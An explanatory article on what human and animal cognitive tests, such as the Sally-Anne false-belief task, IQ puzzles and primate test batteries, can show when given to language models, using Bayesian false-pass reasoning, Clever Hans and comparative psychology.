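# Human and animal cognitive tests applied to language models

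## What does it mean to give a cognitive test to a language model?

A cognitive test is a set of tasks that psychologists use to infer something they cannot observe directly, such as how well a person reasons, how much a child understands of other people's beliefs, or whether a monkey keeps track of food that has gone out of sight. Researchers now also give such tests to language models, the neural networks behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. Some models have done very well, sometimes better than the human comparison group, but researchers disagree on what the scores mean. Any test-taker that produces answers can be given a score, but the meaning of that score depends on the test-taker as well as the test.

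### From items to a claim

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes a test as having items, a rule for scoring each answer, test-takers, and an overall score that averages over the items. One item in the paper asks for the next number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as no error, and any other answer counts as an error of 1. A test battery combines several tasks. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, use the term for sets of at least five tasks from various cognitive domains.

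In a well-known false-belief test for children, an experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who answers "in the basket" has taken into account that Sally did not see the move, while one who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the test in 1985, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children. Psychologists read a correct answer as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others.

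The Primate Cognition Test Battery has 16 tasks, including one with hidden food. The experimenter lines up three cups, moves a smaller cup containing food under one or two of them in turn, and leaves the food under one. The animal then points at a cup. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave this task to 13 long-tailed macaques and five olive baboons. The macaques chose correctly in 65% of trials and the baboons in 71%, compared with 33% expected from guessing. But a monkey could also score this well by picking the cup the experimenter touched last. Schmitt and colleagues therefore added a control condition, a version of the test in which the rival explanation predicts a different result. In this version, the experimenter touched the other cups as well. The macaques still beat chance. The baboons' result fell just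 short of statistical significance, which is hard to interpret with only five animals.

Both examples move from a score to a more general claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process for benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models. Researchers start with a phenomenon, turn it into a task, score the task with a metric, and then make a claim about the phenomenon. Psychologists call the unobserved trait or capacity a construct, and they call the degree to which the score reflects it construct validity. Of the 445 benchmark articles the paper reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

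The monkey results show why the link needs checking. Macaques outscored both chimpanzees and orangutans on the primate battery's "Theory of Mind" scale. But one of the scale's two tasks only records whether the animal looks up when the experimenter does, and a simple orienting reflex could produce that. Schmitt and colleagues kept the name for consistency with earlier work, but declined to conclude that their monkeys attribute mental states.

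A low score needs as much care to interpret as a high one. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a test-taker does on a task, from competence, what the test-taker can do under suitable conditions. Melanie Mitchell gives a classic example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not understand that the toy still exists. Many later developmental psychologists think that the infants do understand, but forget to search or cannot yet coordinate the movements.

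### How a model takes a test

A language model starts as a network whose parameters, often many billions of numbers, are set at random. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feed it through the network, which computes a probability for every possible next token at each point. A training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) lists books, blogs, fan fiction, technical reports and social media posts among the training material. Developers then usually train the model further, such as on sample replies, human ratings of replies and problems with checkable answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

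Many tests are also on the internet with their answers. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data, and it means that a score may reflect memory of the answers instead of skill at the task. Heaven reports that the engineer Horace He checked for this in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, whose training text ended in 2021. GPT-4 solved all ten problems that a coding competition site had posted before 2021, and none of the ten from after 2021. The samples are small and the newer problems may have been harder, but contamination would produce a drop at the same point.

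A researcher gives a language model a test by writing each item into a prompt, the text to which the model responds. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one template to do this for 258 published experiments. Each prompt opens with the same text, which casts the model as a participant in a cognitive science experiment. The prompt then gives the instructions that the human participants read, followed by the story, picture or video, the question, and the answer options, such as a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("completely"). The model has to reply in a set format so that a program can extract the answer.

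Researchers change some tasks so that a language model can take them. The psychologist Taylor Webb wanted to give GPT-3 the picture puzzles known as Raven's Progressive Matrices, which are common in intelligence tests. Because GPT-3 took only text, he and his colleagues encoded the shapes, colours and positions as numbers, so solving their version is not the same as solving Raven's. According to Heaven, Mitchell objected that this removes the visual side of the puzzle and so makes it easier for the program.

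There is more than one way to read off an answer. Usually a program samples it: the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. A researcher with access to the probabilities can also skip the reply and compare how likely each candidate answer is. After the Sally story and the words "Sally will look for her marble in the", the comparison is between P(basket | story) and P(box | story). For an answer of several tokens a₁ … aₙ after a prompt c, the probability is a product:

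P(a₁ … aₙ | c) = P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | c, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

The two methods can give different results. Mitchell cites Hu and Frank, who found in 2024 that the probabilities several fairly small models assigned to sentences distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical ones, but the same models did badly when asked directly about grammaticality.

A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers, and many recent models do so by default. The model predicts each token from the text so far, including these steps, so they change the probabilities of the final answers, somewhat as scrap paper changes what a person can do with a long sum. A score therefore depends on the prompt, the method of reading the answer and how many steps are allowed, as well as on the model.

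A child who returns for a second test a week later is the same child and has some memory of the first visit, but a model usually starts each run from its parameters and the prompt alone. A different opening line can also make the model take on a different character, whose answers may differ. Developers continually replace and update their models, so Wu and colleagues warn that conclusions about a few models at one point in time quickly lose their relevance.

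Wu and colleagues ran each trial ten times per model and found that the answers hardly varied, so ten runs of one model are a poor substitute for ten people. To compare the spread of answers, they had to change the question and ask each model to estimate how a group of human participants would respond. Predicting other people's answers is arguably a different task from answering the question directly.

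Language models are also sensitive to minor variations in the wording of a prompt, so Bean and colleagues recommend deliberately including such variations in a test. Human exams rarely include the same question in several phrasings, and doing so would make little difference with people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) adds that the order of the answer options can shift a score. A researcher who tests only one phrasing does not know how much the score would vary with others.

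### Which tests researchers have used

Exams were the first of these tests to draw public attention. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, as Sühr and colleagues describe it, compared the model's results with the distribution of human scores on academic and professional tests such as the SAT and the LSAT, the American tests for admission to college and law school. OpenAI and Microsoft later showed that GPT-4 could pass parts of the United States medical licensing examination, using questions from behind a paywall to avoid contamination. Other researchers have used intelligence tests and analogy problems. In Webb's experiments, GPT-3 outscored a group of undergraduates on some of the analogy problems. Researchers have also given models theory-of-mind stories like Sally's and personality inventories, in which people rate how well statements describe them. Fewer studies use tasks from animal research.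 Mitchell points to one by Rane and colleagues on transitive inference, which means inferring "A over C" from "A over B" and "B over C".

CogGym, a project by Wu and colleagues, shows how large this work had become by September 2026. It draws 258 experiments from 100 papers on commonsense reasoning, on topics ranging from physical causes to moral blame. The project gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions, such as how much a person is to blame, have no right answer, so the project scores resemblance to people rather than correctness. It uses R², the squared correlation between average human and model answers, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together perfectly. On text experiments, one half of the human participants predicts the other half with an R² of 0.93, after a standard correction for the smaller groups, while the best model reached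 0.59. On video experiments, the human figure was 0.92 and the best model's was 0.43.

Wu and colleagues do not think that better performance explains why the models diverge from people. On the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eleven of 258 experiments is a small sample, but the result gives no sign that the models perform better. Wu and colleagues also checked for contamination by asking models to name the paper behind an experiment from its materials alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175, more than any other model, but closer recall of the title was not associated with a significantly closer match to the human answers. A model could still have learned a study's results without its title.

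### Three claims that a high score may support

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 false-belief stories correctly. The most modest conclusion is a claim about the task: the model answers stories of this kind correctly under prompts of this kind. Even this claim depends on statistical conditions. Freiesleben's list of them includes that the items are a representative sample, that there are enough of them, and that they are independent of the test-taker, which contamination violates.

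A stronger claim is that the model's success will generalise to related tasks, such as a conversation in which one speaker has missed a piece of news. People who do well on one test tend to do well on similar ones, but for models this needs separate evidence. GPT-3 beat undergraduates on some of Webb's analogy problems but failed one that developmental psychologists give to children. The task is to move gumballs between two bowls using objects such as a posterboard and a cardboard tube, and a story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles hints at how to do it. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate procedures that made no mechanical sense. GPT-3 is an old model, so its failure is no guide to what current models can do, but it shows that a test-taker that is not human can do well on one test of "analogy" and fail another. Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at Cambridge, told Heaven that testing a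 system on a particular task is perfectly reasonable, but that making claims about general abilities from that task is not useful.

The strongest claim, the capacity claim, is that the model has the ability people use to solve these tests. For the Sally story, this would mean that the model keeps track of what Sally has seen, holds her belief apart from the facts, and answers correctly because it does so. Readers tend to adopt this claim without noticing. Freiesleben points out that people understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described another person, and then expect the related abilities that such a person would have. More correct answers can't establish the claim by themselves, because a different process might give the same answers as the human one across a wide range of stories and then give different answers on stories nobody has tested. What a model would need in order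 to have such a capacity, rather than just behave as if it did, is also open to dispute. The capacity claim is the main subject here, and the other two matter mostly for how far they can support it.

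## Why does a test score count as evidence of a capacity?

To claim that a capacity produced the answers on a test, a researcher needs some reason to think that the answers would have been different without it. With people, that reason is so familiar that psychologists seldom state it. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether it still holds for them.

### The argument in three premises

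The first premise is that passing a test is evidence of a capacity to the extent that systems with the capacity pass more often than systems without it. Asking children for their first names would be a useless test of theory of mind, because children who cannot yet attribute beliefs to others would pass too. The Sally story is a better test because those children tend to fail it by choosing the box.

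Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability of the capacity before the test. Let h be the share of systems with the capacity that pass, and f the share of systems without it that pass anyway, which can be called the false-pass rate. Then:

P(capacity | pass) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

If h and f are equal, the result is p, so a pass is no evidence of the capacity. The larger h is relative to f, the stronger the evidence a pass provides.

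The second premise is that psychologists know both rates for humans, at least roughly, from long experience. An IQ test consists of questions and a database of earlier results. MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result advanced AI machine matches four year old child's score* (2015) notes that test makers have to redo both the questions and the database for each age group, because a test for adults is unlikely to reveal much about four-year-olds. So even among people, test makers do not assume that a test for one group works for another.

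Nobody can sort children in advance into those who have theory of mind and those who lack it, so we can't directly measure how often children without it pass a test. Even the share of autistic children who passed the Sally-Anne test in 1985 is not a false-pass rate, since some of them may have understood that Sally had a false belief. The evidence is indirect, in that people who pass a good test also tend to do well on related tests and to behave outside the laboratory as someone with the capacity would.

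The third premise is that the false-pass rate is unknown for an unfamiliar system. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, write that inferences from psychological experiments depend on many background assumptions about how humans operate, and that there is no a priori reason to expect these to hold for language models. Teachers know the usual ways students cheat in exams and guard against them, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a new kind of test-taker could pass without the capacity being tested.

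A model that passes a test by unusual means may still have the capacity being tested. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned a general method for addition different from the one people use. Such a model can add, whereas one that relies on a huge table of memorised sums cannot. A method counts against the capacity when it works on the test but fails elsewhere.

With a single model there is also no "share" to count, so the false-pass rate has to mean how strongly one should expect this model to pass if it lacked the capacity, judging by systems like it. The useful comparison is with other systems trained on human writing. Comparing it with all possible computer programs would make the rate tiny, because nearly all of them would respond to the Sally story with nonsense or nothing.

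### What the unknown rate does to a pass

Suppose that the capacity is as likely as not before the test, so p is 0.5, and that 90% of systems with the capacity pass. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual model. If only 5% of systems without the capacity pass, as might be true of a good test given to people, a pass raises the probability to about 0.95. Higher false-pass rates give very different results:

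| Systems without the capacity that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unknown, with equal weight on all three rates | 0.64 | 0.17 |

The 0.64 in the last row is lower than 0.68, the average of the three figures above it, because a pass also changes the probabilities of the three false-pass rates. A pass makes the capacity more probable, but it also makes it more probable that the test is easy to pass without the capacity. A pass is more likely if the false-pass rate is 90% than if it is 5%, so after a pass the probability of the 5% rate falls from a third to 22%, and that of the 90% rate rises from a third to 42%.

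A fail still looks very informative in the last row, but only because of the example's assumption that 90% of systems with the capacity would pass. For an unfamiliar system, that rate is uncertain too.

Adding more tests may not help much. If two tests each have a false-pass rate of 60%, and results on one are independent of results on the other, then passing both raises the probability that a system has the capacity from 0.60 to 0.69. But if exactly the same systems pass both, because one shortcut works on both, the probability stays at 0.60. Similarly, testing a model on a hundredth false-belief story may reveal little more about how it arrives at its answers than the first ten did.

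### No support, or less support?

People who accept these premises may still disagree about what follows from them. According to a strong thesis, a pass supports the capacity claim only if there is evidence, apart from the test result, that the system shares the features that made the test informative in people. According to a weak thesis, a pass without that evidence gives some support, but less than it would for a person, and nobody knows how much less.

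The argument does not establish the strong thesis. A pass gives no support only if systems without the capacity pass as often as systems with it, which is 90% of the time in the example. Someone who doesn't know the false-pass rate should still count a pass as some evidence of the capacity if the rates they consider possible, weighted by probability, average less than 90%.

The weak thesis does follow, given two easily overlooked assumptions. One is that having the capacity makes a pass more likely overall. If only half of the systems with the capacity would pass, then equal weight on the same three false-pass rates gives a 0.49 probability of the capacity after a pass, slightly lower than before the test. A pass can lower the probability when systems without the capacity do better on the test. For example, a test-taker that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly and without mistakes is more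 likely to be a calculator than a person doing sums.

The other assumption is that the false-pass rate is probably higher for an unfamiliar system than for people. This is plausible for a test whose makers spent years removing questions that people could answer for the wrong reasons, since they had no need to look for shortcuts a machine could use. But it need not always hold, because an unfamiliar system could also lack a shortcut that people use.

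How strongly a pass supports the capacity depends heavily on how the three rates are weighted, and nobody has a good way to choose the weights. Putting 80% of the weight on the 5% rate and splitting the rest evenly between the other two gives a probability of 0.83 after a pass, while putting 80% on the 90% rate instead gives 0.53. A defender of the strong thesis could refuse to choose weights and say only that the probability lies between 0.50 and 0.95. A pass would then give no support that anyone can rely on. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to announce, but it is a weaker claim than the original thesis.

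### Chess

Chess is probably the best-known case of a test that worked for people and failed for machines. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that psychologists already knew that chess involves reasoning and search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes the hope that a program able to play well would need these abilities too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by looking ahead through possible moves and replies and choosing the move with the best guaranteed outcome. According to Chollet, researchers found that building it had taught them little, if anything, about human thought.

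Chollet thinks that Newell was right about people. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays at a high level must have learned it with a general ability that they could have used to learn many other things. The false-pass rate is close to zero among humans but close to 100% among programs built to play chess, because those programs can take shortcuts unrelated to human thinking.

The same chess moves are strong evidence of general ability when Kasparov plays them and weak evidence when Deep Blue does. A critic can therefore be impressed by Kasparov and not by Deep Blue without moving the goalposts, as critics of AI have long been accused of doing. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, observed that every time someone got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not thinking.

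Chollet goes further, defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's work, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to this definition. The point about chess depends only on the fact that people and chess programs acquire their skill in different ways, not on Chollet's definition. Even his conclusion does not establish the strong thesis, because a skill that does not demonstrate general ability may still make it somewhat more likely.

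It is less clear how far the Deep Blue case applies to language models. Deep Blue's engineers wrote down how it would choose moves, so they did not have to guess whether it was using a general ability, but nobody writes down how a language model will answer the Sally story. Chollet's answer is that developers can also "buy" skill with training data. He imagines a table that stores past situations with good responses and handles a new situation by finding the closest stored one. With enough entries, it could play any video game well but would be nearly helpless at anything else.

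OpenAI Five, a game-playing system from 2019, learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. So a system that learns from data can reach a very high score without the flexibility that the score would indicate in a person. This example doesn't show whether a current language model has done the same on a particular test.

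### A small program with an average IQ

Chollet also imagines an engineer who studies one task from an IQ test, works out a solution and writes it as a program. He says the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) had already presented something very close to this, about 960 lines of Perl code that scored near the human average.

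The program identifies each question's type by searching for keywords, such as "number" together with "sequence". For a number sequence, it checks a short list of familiar patterns, such as a constant difference (7, 10, 13, 16) or a constant ratio (3, 6, 12, 24), and calculates the next number. For a puzzle like "wi..nt", which asks for letters that complete the first word and begin the second, it tries possibilities from a word list until one fits, such as "re", which makes "wire" and "rent".

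The program scored between 59 and 112.5 on 12 tests, with an average of 96.27. Sanghi and Dowe helped the program by reformatting most of the questions by hand, and they admit that a small change in format could make it fail. It had no method for number matrices, directions, pictures or finding the odd one out. When it could not process a question, they also gave it the score expected from guessing, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options.

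So the program did not take the tests as a person would, and 96.27 is not an IQ in the ordinary sense. The result still illustrates the third premise. Anyone who reads the code can see that the program has no general ability to reason, yet its scores would count as normal intelligence in a person.

The 2003 paper leaves the conclusion open. It mentions that some might call the program intelligent, but also suggests that IQ tests may just be easy to automate, because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers. Dowe was more definite nine years later, after Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers in the journal *Intelligence* to test their systems with IQ tests. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) replied that a third-year undergraduate had more or less done so already, in a quarter of a semester, and that the aim had been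 to show that conventional IQ tests are not for machines.

They reason that psychologists have spent over a century refining IQ tests to work well for humans, and that the tests rely on many things almost all humans share. Machines have much less in common. There is no average machine to compare a score with, and a programmer can write a program that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. Psychologists often judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, but there is no obvious population of machines on which to do the same.

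Keeping only the questions that machines get wrong would produce a test that separates people from current machines, but there is no particular reason to expect it to measure intelligence, and someone would have to replace it whenever machines improve. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare such a test to a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

Giving the task a precise mathematical definition does not by itself keep the false-pass rate low either. Hernández-Orallo had earlier helped design the C-test, a set of sequence puzzles in which a puzzle's difficulty is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. In a small and, by his own account, amateur experiment, people's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on some IQ tests. The Perl program did slightly better than people on the C-test.

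Dowe and Hernández-Orallo state as a general principle that measurement is harder and less efficient the less the tester knows about the test subject, which is very close to the weak thesis. They also accept customised tests for machines the tester knows something about. Despite their paper's title, they do not consider a machine's test results worthless.

### The circularity problem

The test result cannot by itself show that the test is valid for the model. It is circular to infer from a pass on the false-belief test that the model tracks beliefs as people do, and then that the test is valid for it, because the first inference already assumes the test is valid. In the worked example, a pass even lowered the probability that the false-pass rate was 5%, the rate at which the test would have been as informative for the system as for people.

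*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) points out a circularity in using personality tests as evidence that language models have personalities. Before psychologists use a questionnaire on a new group of people, they check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. But this definition applies only to individuals who have the trait. Interpreting a language model's score in the usual way therefore requires assuming that the model has a personality in the human sense, so the score can't be evidence that it does.

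The details of the answers can be more useful than the score. Sühr and colleagues found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted, which is unusual in people. The Perl program scored 112.5 on one test and 59 on another, which would also be unusual in a person. Patterns like these are evidence against similarity to people, and they come from the tests themselves, so the reasoning is not entirely circular.

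A system trained on human text may reproduce a human pattern of answers without sharing its cause, which makes the pattern weaker evidence of a human-like process. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a forum post about models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generation, argues that human-looking errors are not much evidence either, because there are many ways to arrive at a wrong answer. The post compares this to a person who works out in their head what a short computer program will print, without doing anything like what the computer does.

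One commenter disagreed and listed more than a dozen papers that compare language models with human brain activity. The post's author replied that these papers concern only the brain's language processing, not human cognition as a whole. Either way, this kind of evidence could avoid the circular reasoning, because it does not depend on the model's test score.

### Does demanding similarity lead to incoherence?

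Some philosophers think critics of behavioural tests have gone too far. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) criticises what he calls the overattribution heuristic, the rule that behaviour is no evidence for a general cognitive ability in an AI system unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. The rule is a defence against people's habit of attributing minds too readily, known as the ELIZA effect after a 1960s program that people took for a therapist. The theoretical reason is some feature of the system, such as symbol grounding, a connection between words and the things they refer to. If the feature is known similarity to humans, the rule becomes the strong thesis.

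Rushing writes H for the ability, E for passing the test and A for the feature, and expresses the rule as four conditions:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). A pass alone changes nothing.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the system has the feature, a pass supports the ability.
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If it lacks the feature, a fail counts against the ability.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). After a pass, learning that the system has the feature adds support.

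He proves that these conditions imply P(A | not E) > P(A | E), which means a system is more likely to have the feature if it fails the test than if it passes. A trash can's failure to answer questions would then be evidence that it has symbol grounding, and an undergraduate's success in answering them would be evidence that the undergraduate lacks it.

For example, suppose that a system with the feature has the ability with probability 0.9 after a pass and 0.5 after a fail, and that a system without the feature has it with probability 0.3 after a pass and 0.1 after a fail. When nobody knows whether the feature is present, the overall probability of the ability is an average of the "with" and "without" figures, weighted by how likely the feature is. Both figures are higher after a pass, but condition 1 requires the average to stay the same, so the feature must be less likely after a pass than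 after a fail. If its probability is 0.2 after a pass and 0.8 after a fail, both averages are 0.42.

The proof is sound. A critic might relax condition 3 and say that, without the feature, neither a pass nor a fail matters, but the same conclusion follows as long as a system that fails has some chance of having the feature. The critic can consistently say that behaviour gives no support if the feature is absent, but this is different from saying that it gives no support when nobody knows whether the feature is absent.

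However, whether the conclusion is absurd depends on the feature. Symbol grounding should help a system answer questions, so a fail should count against the system having it. Other features matter because they rule out shortcuts, and a fail can reasonably count in their favour. If an exam's answers may have leaked, for example, students who fail are more likely than students who pass to have had no access to them. Similarly, in the worked example, a fail raises the probability of the 5% false-pass rate from a third to 60%. Known similarity can include features of this kind, so Rushing's proof does not refute every version of the strong thesis. A simpler objection still applies, because condition 1 requires the two pass rates to be exactly equal, and ignorance gives no reason to expect that.

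Rushing also rejects a softer rule, on which behaviour gives very little evidence without a theoretical reason. This looks more threatening to the weak thesis. He calls the small gain from a pass ε, so that P(H | E) − P(H) = ε, and derives:

P(H | E) = P(H | not E) + ε / P(not E)

If the last term is close to zero, a pass and a fail lead to nearly the same probability, and in most cases the original problem returns. If it is not close to zero even though ε is tiny, failing must be rare. Rushing thinks this is also unacceptable, because it makes sophisticated behaviour common in the world.

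This is not so hard to accept for language models. If 80% of systems without the capacity pass, and the other numbers from the worked example stay the same, a pass raises the probability of the capacity only from 0.50 to 0.53, a fail lowers it to 0.33, and 85% of all the systems pass. A sceptic suspects roughly this of models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including many stories about mistaken beliefs, though it would be absurd to believe it of trash cans. The weak thesis is also only that the size of the support is unknown, not that it is tiny.

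Rushing proposes considering the causal models that could explain the behaviour, giving each a probability, and working out what each implies about the ability. New results then change the probabilities of both the explanations and the ability. The calculation with three false-pass rates is a simple case of this, so his alternative is compatible with the weak thesis. He adds that surprising behaviour should sometimes change theories of cognition, and that a researcher who is confident that some architecture cannot reason should become less confident when it does things the theory did not predict.

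Researchers can only weigh explanations they have thought of. A psychologist who had seen only the Perl program's better scores might not have considered that keyword matching and a word list could produce them.

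## What supports the inference when the subject is an animal?

Comparative psychologists, who study cognition across species, usually know a lot about an animal before they test it, including its ancestry, its body and brain, how it lives in the wild and how it learns. They use this knowledge to infer how a macaque found food in a test, because they can't ask the macaque or assume it found the food the way a person would. How much the knowledge helps depends on the species and the test.

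### Common descent

Biologists call a trait homologous if two species inherited it from a common ancestor, as humans and chimpanzees may have inherited tool use. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, Sober (2000) asks when common ancestry makes the human case evidence about another species. Suppose humans and chimpanzees both show some behaviour, and humans show it because they have a mental capacity M. The question is whether chimpanzees also have M or produce the behaviour through a different mechanism, A.

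If an early ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had neither M nor A, a single evolutionary change before their lineages split could have given both species M. If humans have M and chimpanzees have A, at least two changes must have occurred. Biologists often prefer the hypothesis that requires fewer changes, a rule they call cladistic parsimony, and here it favours the hypothesis that both species have M. The primatologist Frans de Waal had already used this argument to defend attributing human-like mental states to animals, adding that it is strongest for close relatives.

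Sober thinks that counting changes matters only because it tracks probability. He derives the following inequality:

P(humans have M | chimpanzees have M) > P(humans have M | chimpanzees have A)

The inference requires three assumptions: a species is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it, no change is certain or impossible, and lineages evolve independently after they split. The human case then supports M in chimpanzees, but the inequality does not show how strong that support is.

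De Waal's point about close relatives follows if evolution runs at the same rate on every branch. Sober treats the correlation between two species as the product of the links on the path between them. For example, if the links from humans and from chimpanzees to their common ancestor are both 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Humans and monkeys share an older ancestor. If the link from the human-chimpanzee ancestor back to that older one is 0.8, the human side of the path comes to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The monkey's branch is equally long in this example, so it is also 0.72, and the correlation falls to 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52.

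The argument fails if species between the two being compared lack the behaviour, because it then probably evolved twice and parsimony no longer favours either mechanism. This is why "slave-making" in ants is no reason to attribute human motives to them. Parsimony is also neutral if we know that the two species produce the behaviour with different neural machinery, although they could still have the same mental capacity.

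Sober adds in a footnote that the two hypotheses are equally parsimonious if A is the ancestral condition. This may be common, since the rival explanation often appeals to an old and widespread trait. The macaques that looked up when the experimenter did may be an example. If the common ancestor of humans and macaques already had an orienting reflex, parsimony gives no reason to think that macaques do anything more.

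Even a close relative may differ from humans in the capacity being tested. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that humans handle symbols and abstract relations in a way that other animals only approximate, and that this discontinuity appears in nearly every domain of cognition. If they are right, many of the capacities psychologists most want to test for appeared after the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

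Sober compares the general problem to two urns of coloured balls. Drawing a thousand balls from one urn doesn't help to guess the colours in the other unless something connects the two. Common ancestry is one connection, and a shared teacher could be another, because students of the same teacher tend to resemble each other. He doubts that building a computer to behave like a person creates the right kind of connection.

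### Bodies and ways of life

Gibbons once seemed unable to use tools because they did not pick up the ones researchers put on the ground. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains that gibbons live in trees and have hands that are suited to swinging but bad at picking things up off the ground. When researchers hung the tools from a branch instead, the gibbons used them readily.

Knowing how an animal lives also suggests rival explanations for its success. Crows drop nuts onto roads and eat them once the shells crack. They may have learned to use cars as nutcrackers, or they may be dropping nuts from a height as their ancestors did before there were cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* suggests checking whether crows behave differently when cars approach, while controlling for factors such as the season and the distance to nut trees.

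Similar behaviour can mislead even when the animal is a fairly close relative of humans. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell shows photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling happily. The baby probably is happy, but the monkey's expression shows terror, and the robot is moving its face as programmed. People who study monkeys know what the expression means because they have observed when monkeys make it, which a single photograph can't show.

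### Clever Hans

The best-known mistake in the study of animal minds concerns Hans, a horse owned by a German named Wilhelm von Osten. Hans could apparently do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. He answered by tapping a hoof, either to give a number or to pick one of several options. Many observers suspected a trick, but Hans could also answer when von Osten was away. By 1904 many scientists believed that the horse could think like a human.

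A scientific commission assigned the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to test Hans. Most of Pfungst's experiments compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013). For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes the result as three correct answers in 31 tests. When Pfungst repeated each test immediately after telling the questioners the sum, Hans was nearly always right.

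The repetition matters because a horse might do badly just because people are whispering in his ear. The place, the people and the kind of sum stayed the same, but Hans could answer only when somebody else knew the answer. If he had been able to add with 90% accuracy, the chance of his getting three or fewer sums right out of 31 would have been less than one in a trillion trillion.

Pfungst also found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, which started the horse tapping. Indiana Public Media's *The Case of the Clever Horse* describes how von Osten stood a little taller when Hans reached the right number. Von Osten did not know he was doing this. Pfungst knew about the cues and tried to suppress them, but Hans could still read his face.

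Hans had an impressive ability, but not the one people had credited him with. Pfungst found this out by testing a specific rival explanation in a condition where it predicted a different result from arithmetic. He didn't need to examine Hans's brain or settle how closely horses resemble people.

### Dogs and hidden objects

Testers can also wrongly conclude that an animal lacks an ability. Object permanence is the ability to keep track of an object that has gone out of sight, which Piaget thought young infants lacked. Researchers tested it in dogs with a task called invisible displacement. The experimenter puts a reward into a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. A dog that has kept track of the reward should search behind the screen. Dogs did not do this reliably, and early studies concluded that they lacked object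 permanence (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*).

Later research found that the container distracted the dogs, which followed it instead of the reward. In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues reported that using such a container made dogs do worse even on tasks where they could see the reward being moved. These tasks do not require a dog to work out an unseen movement, so something else must have made the dogs do worse.

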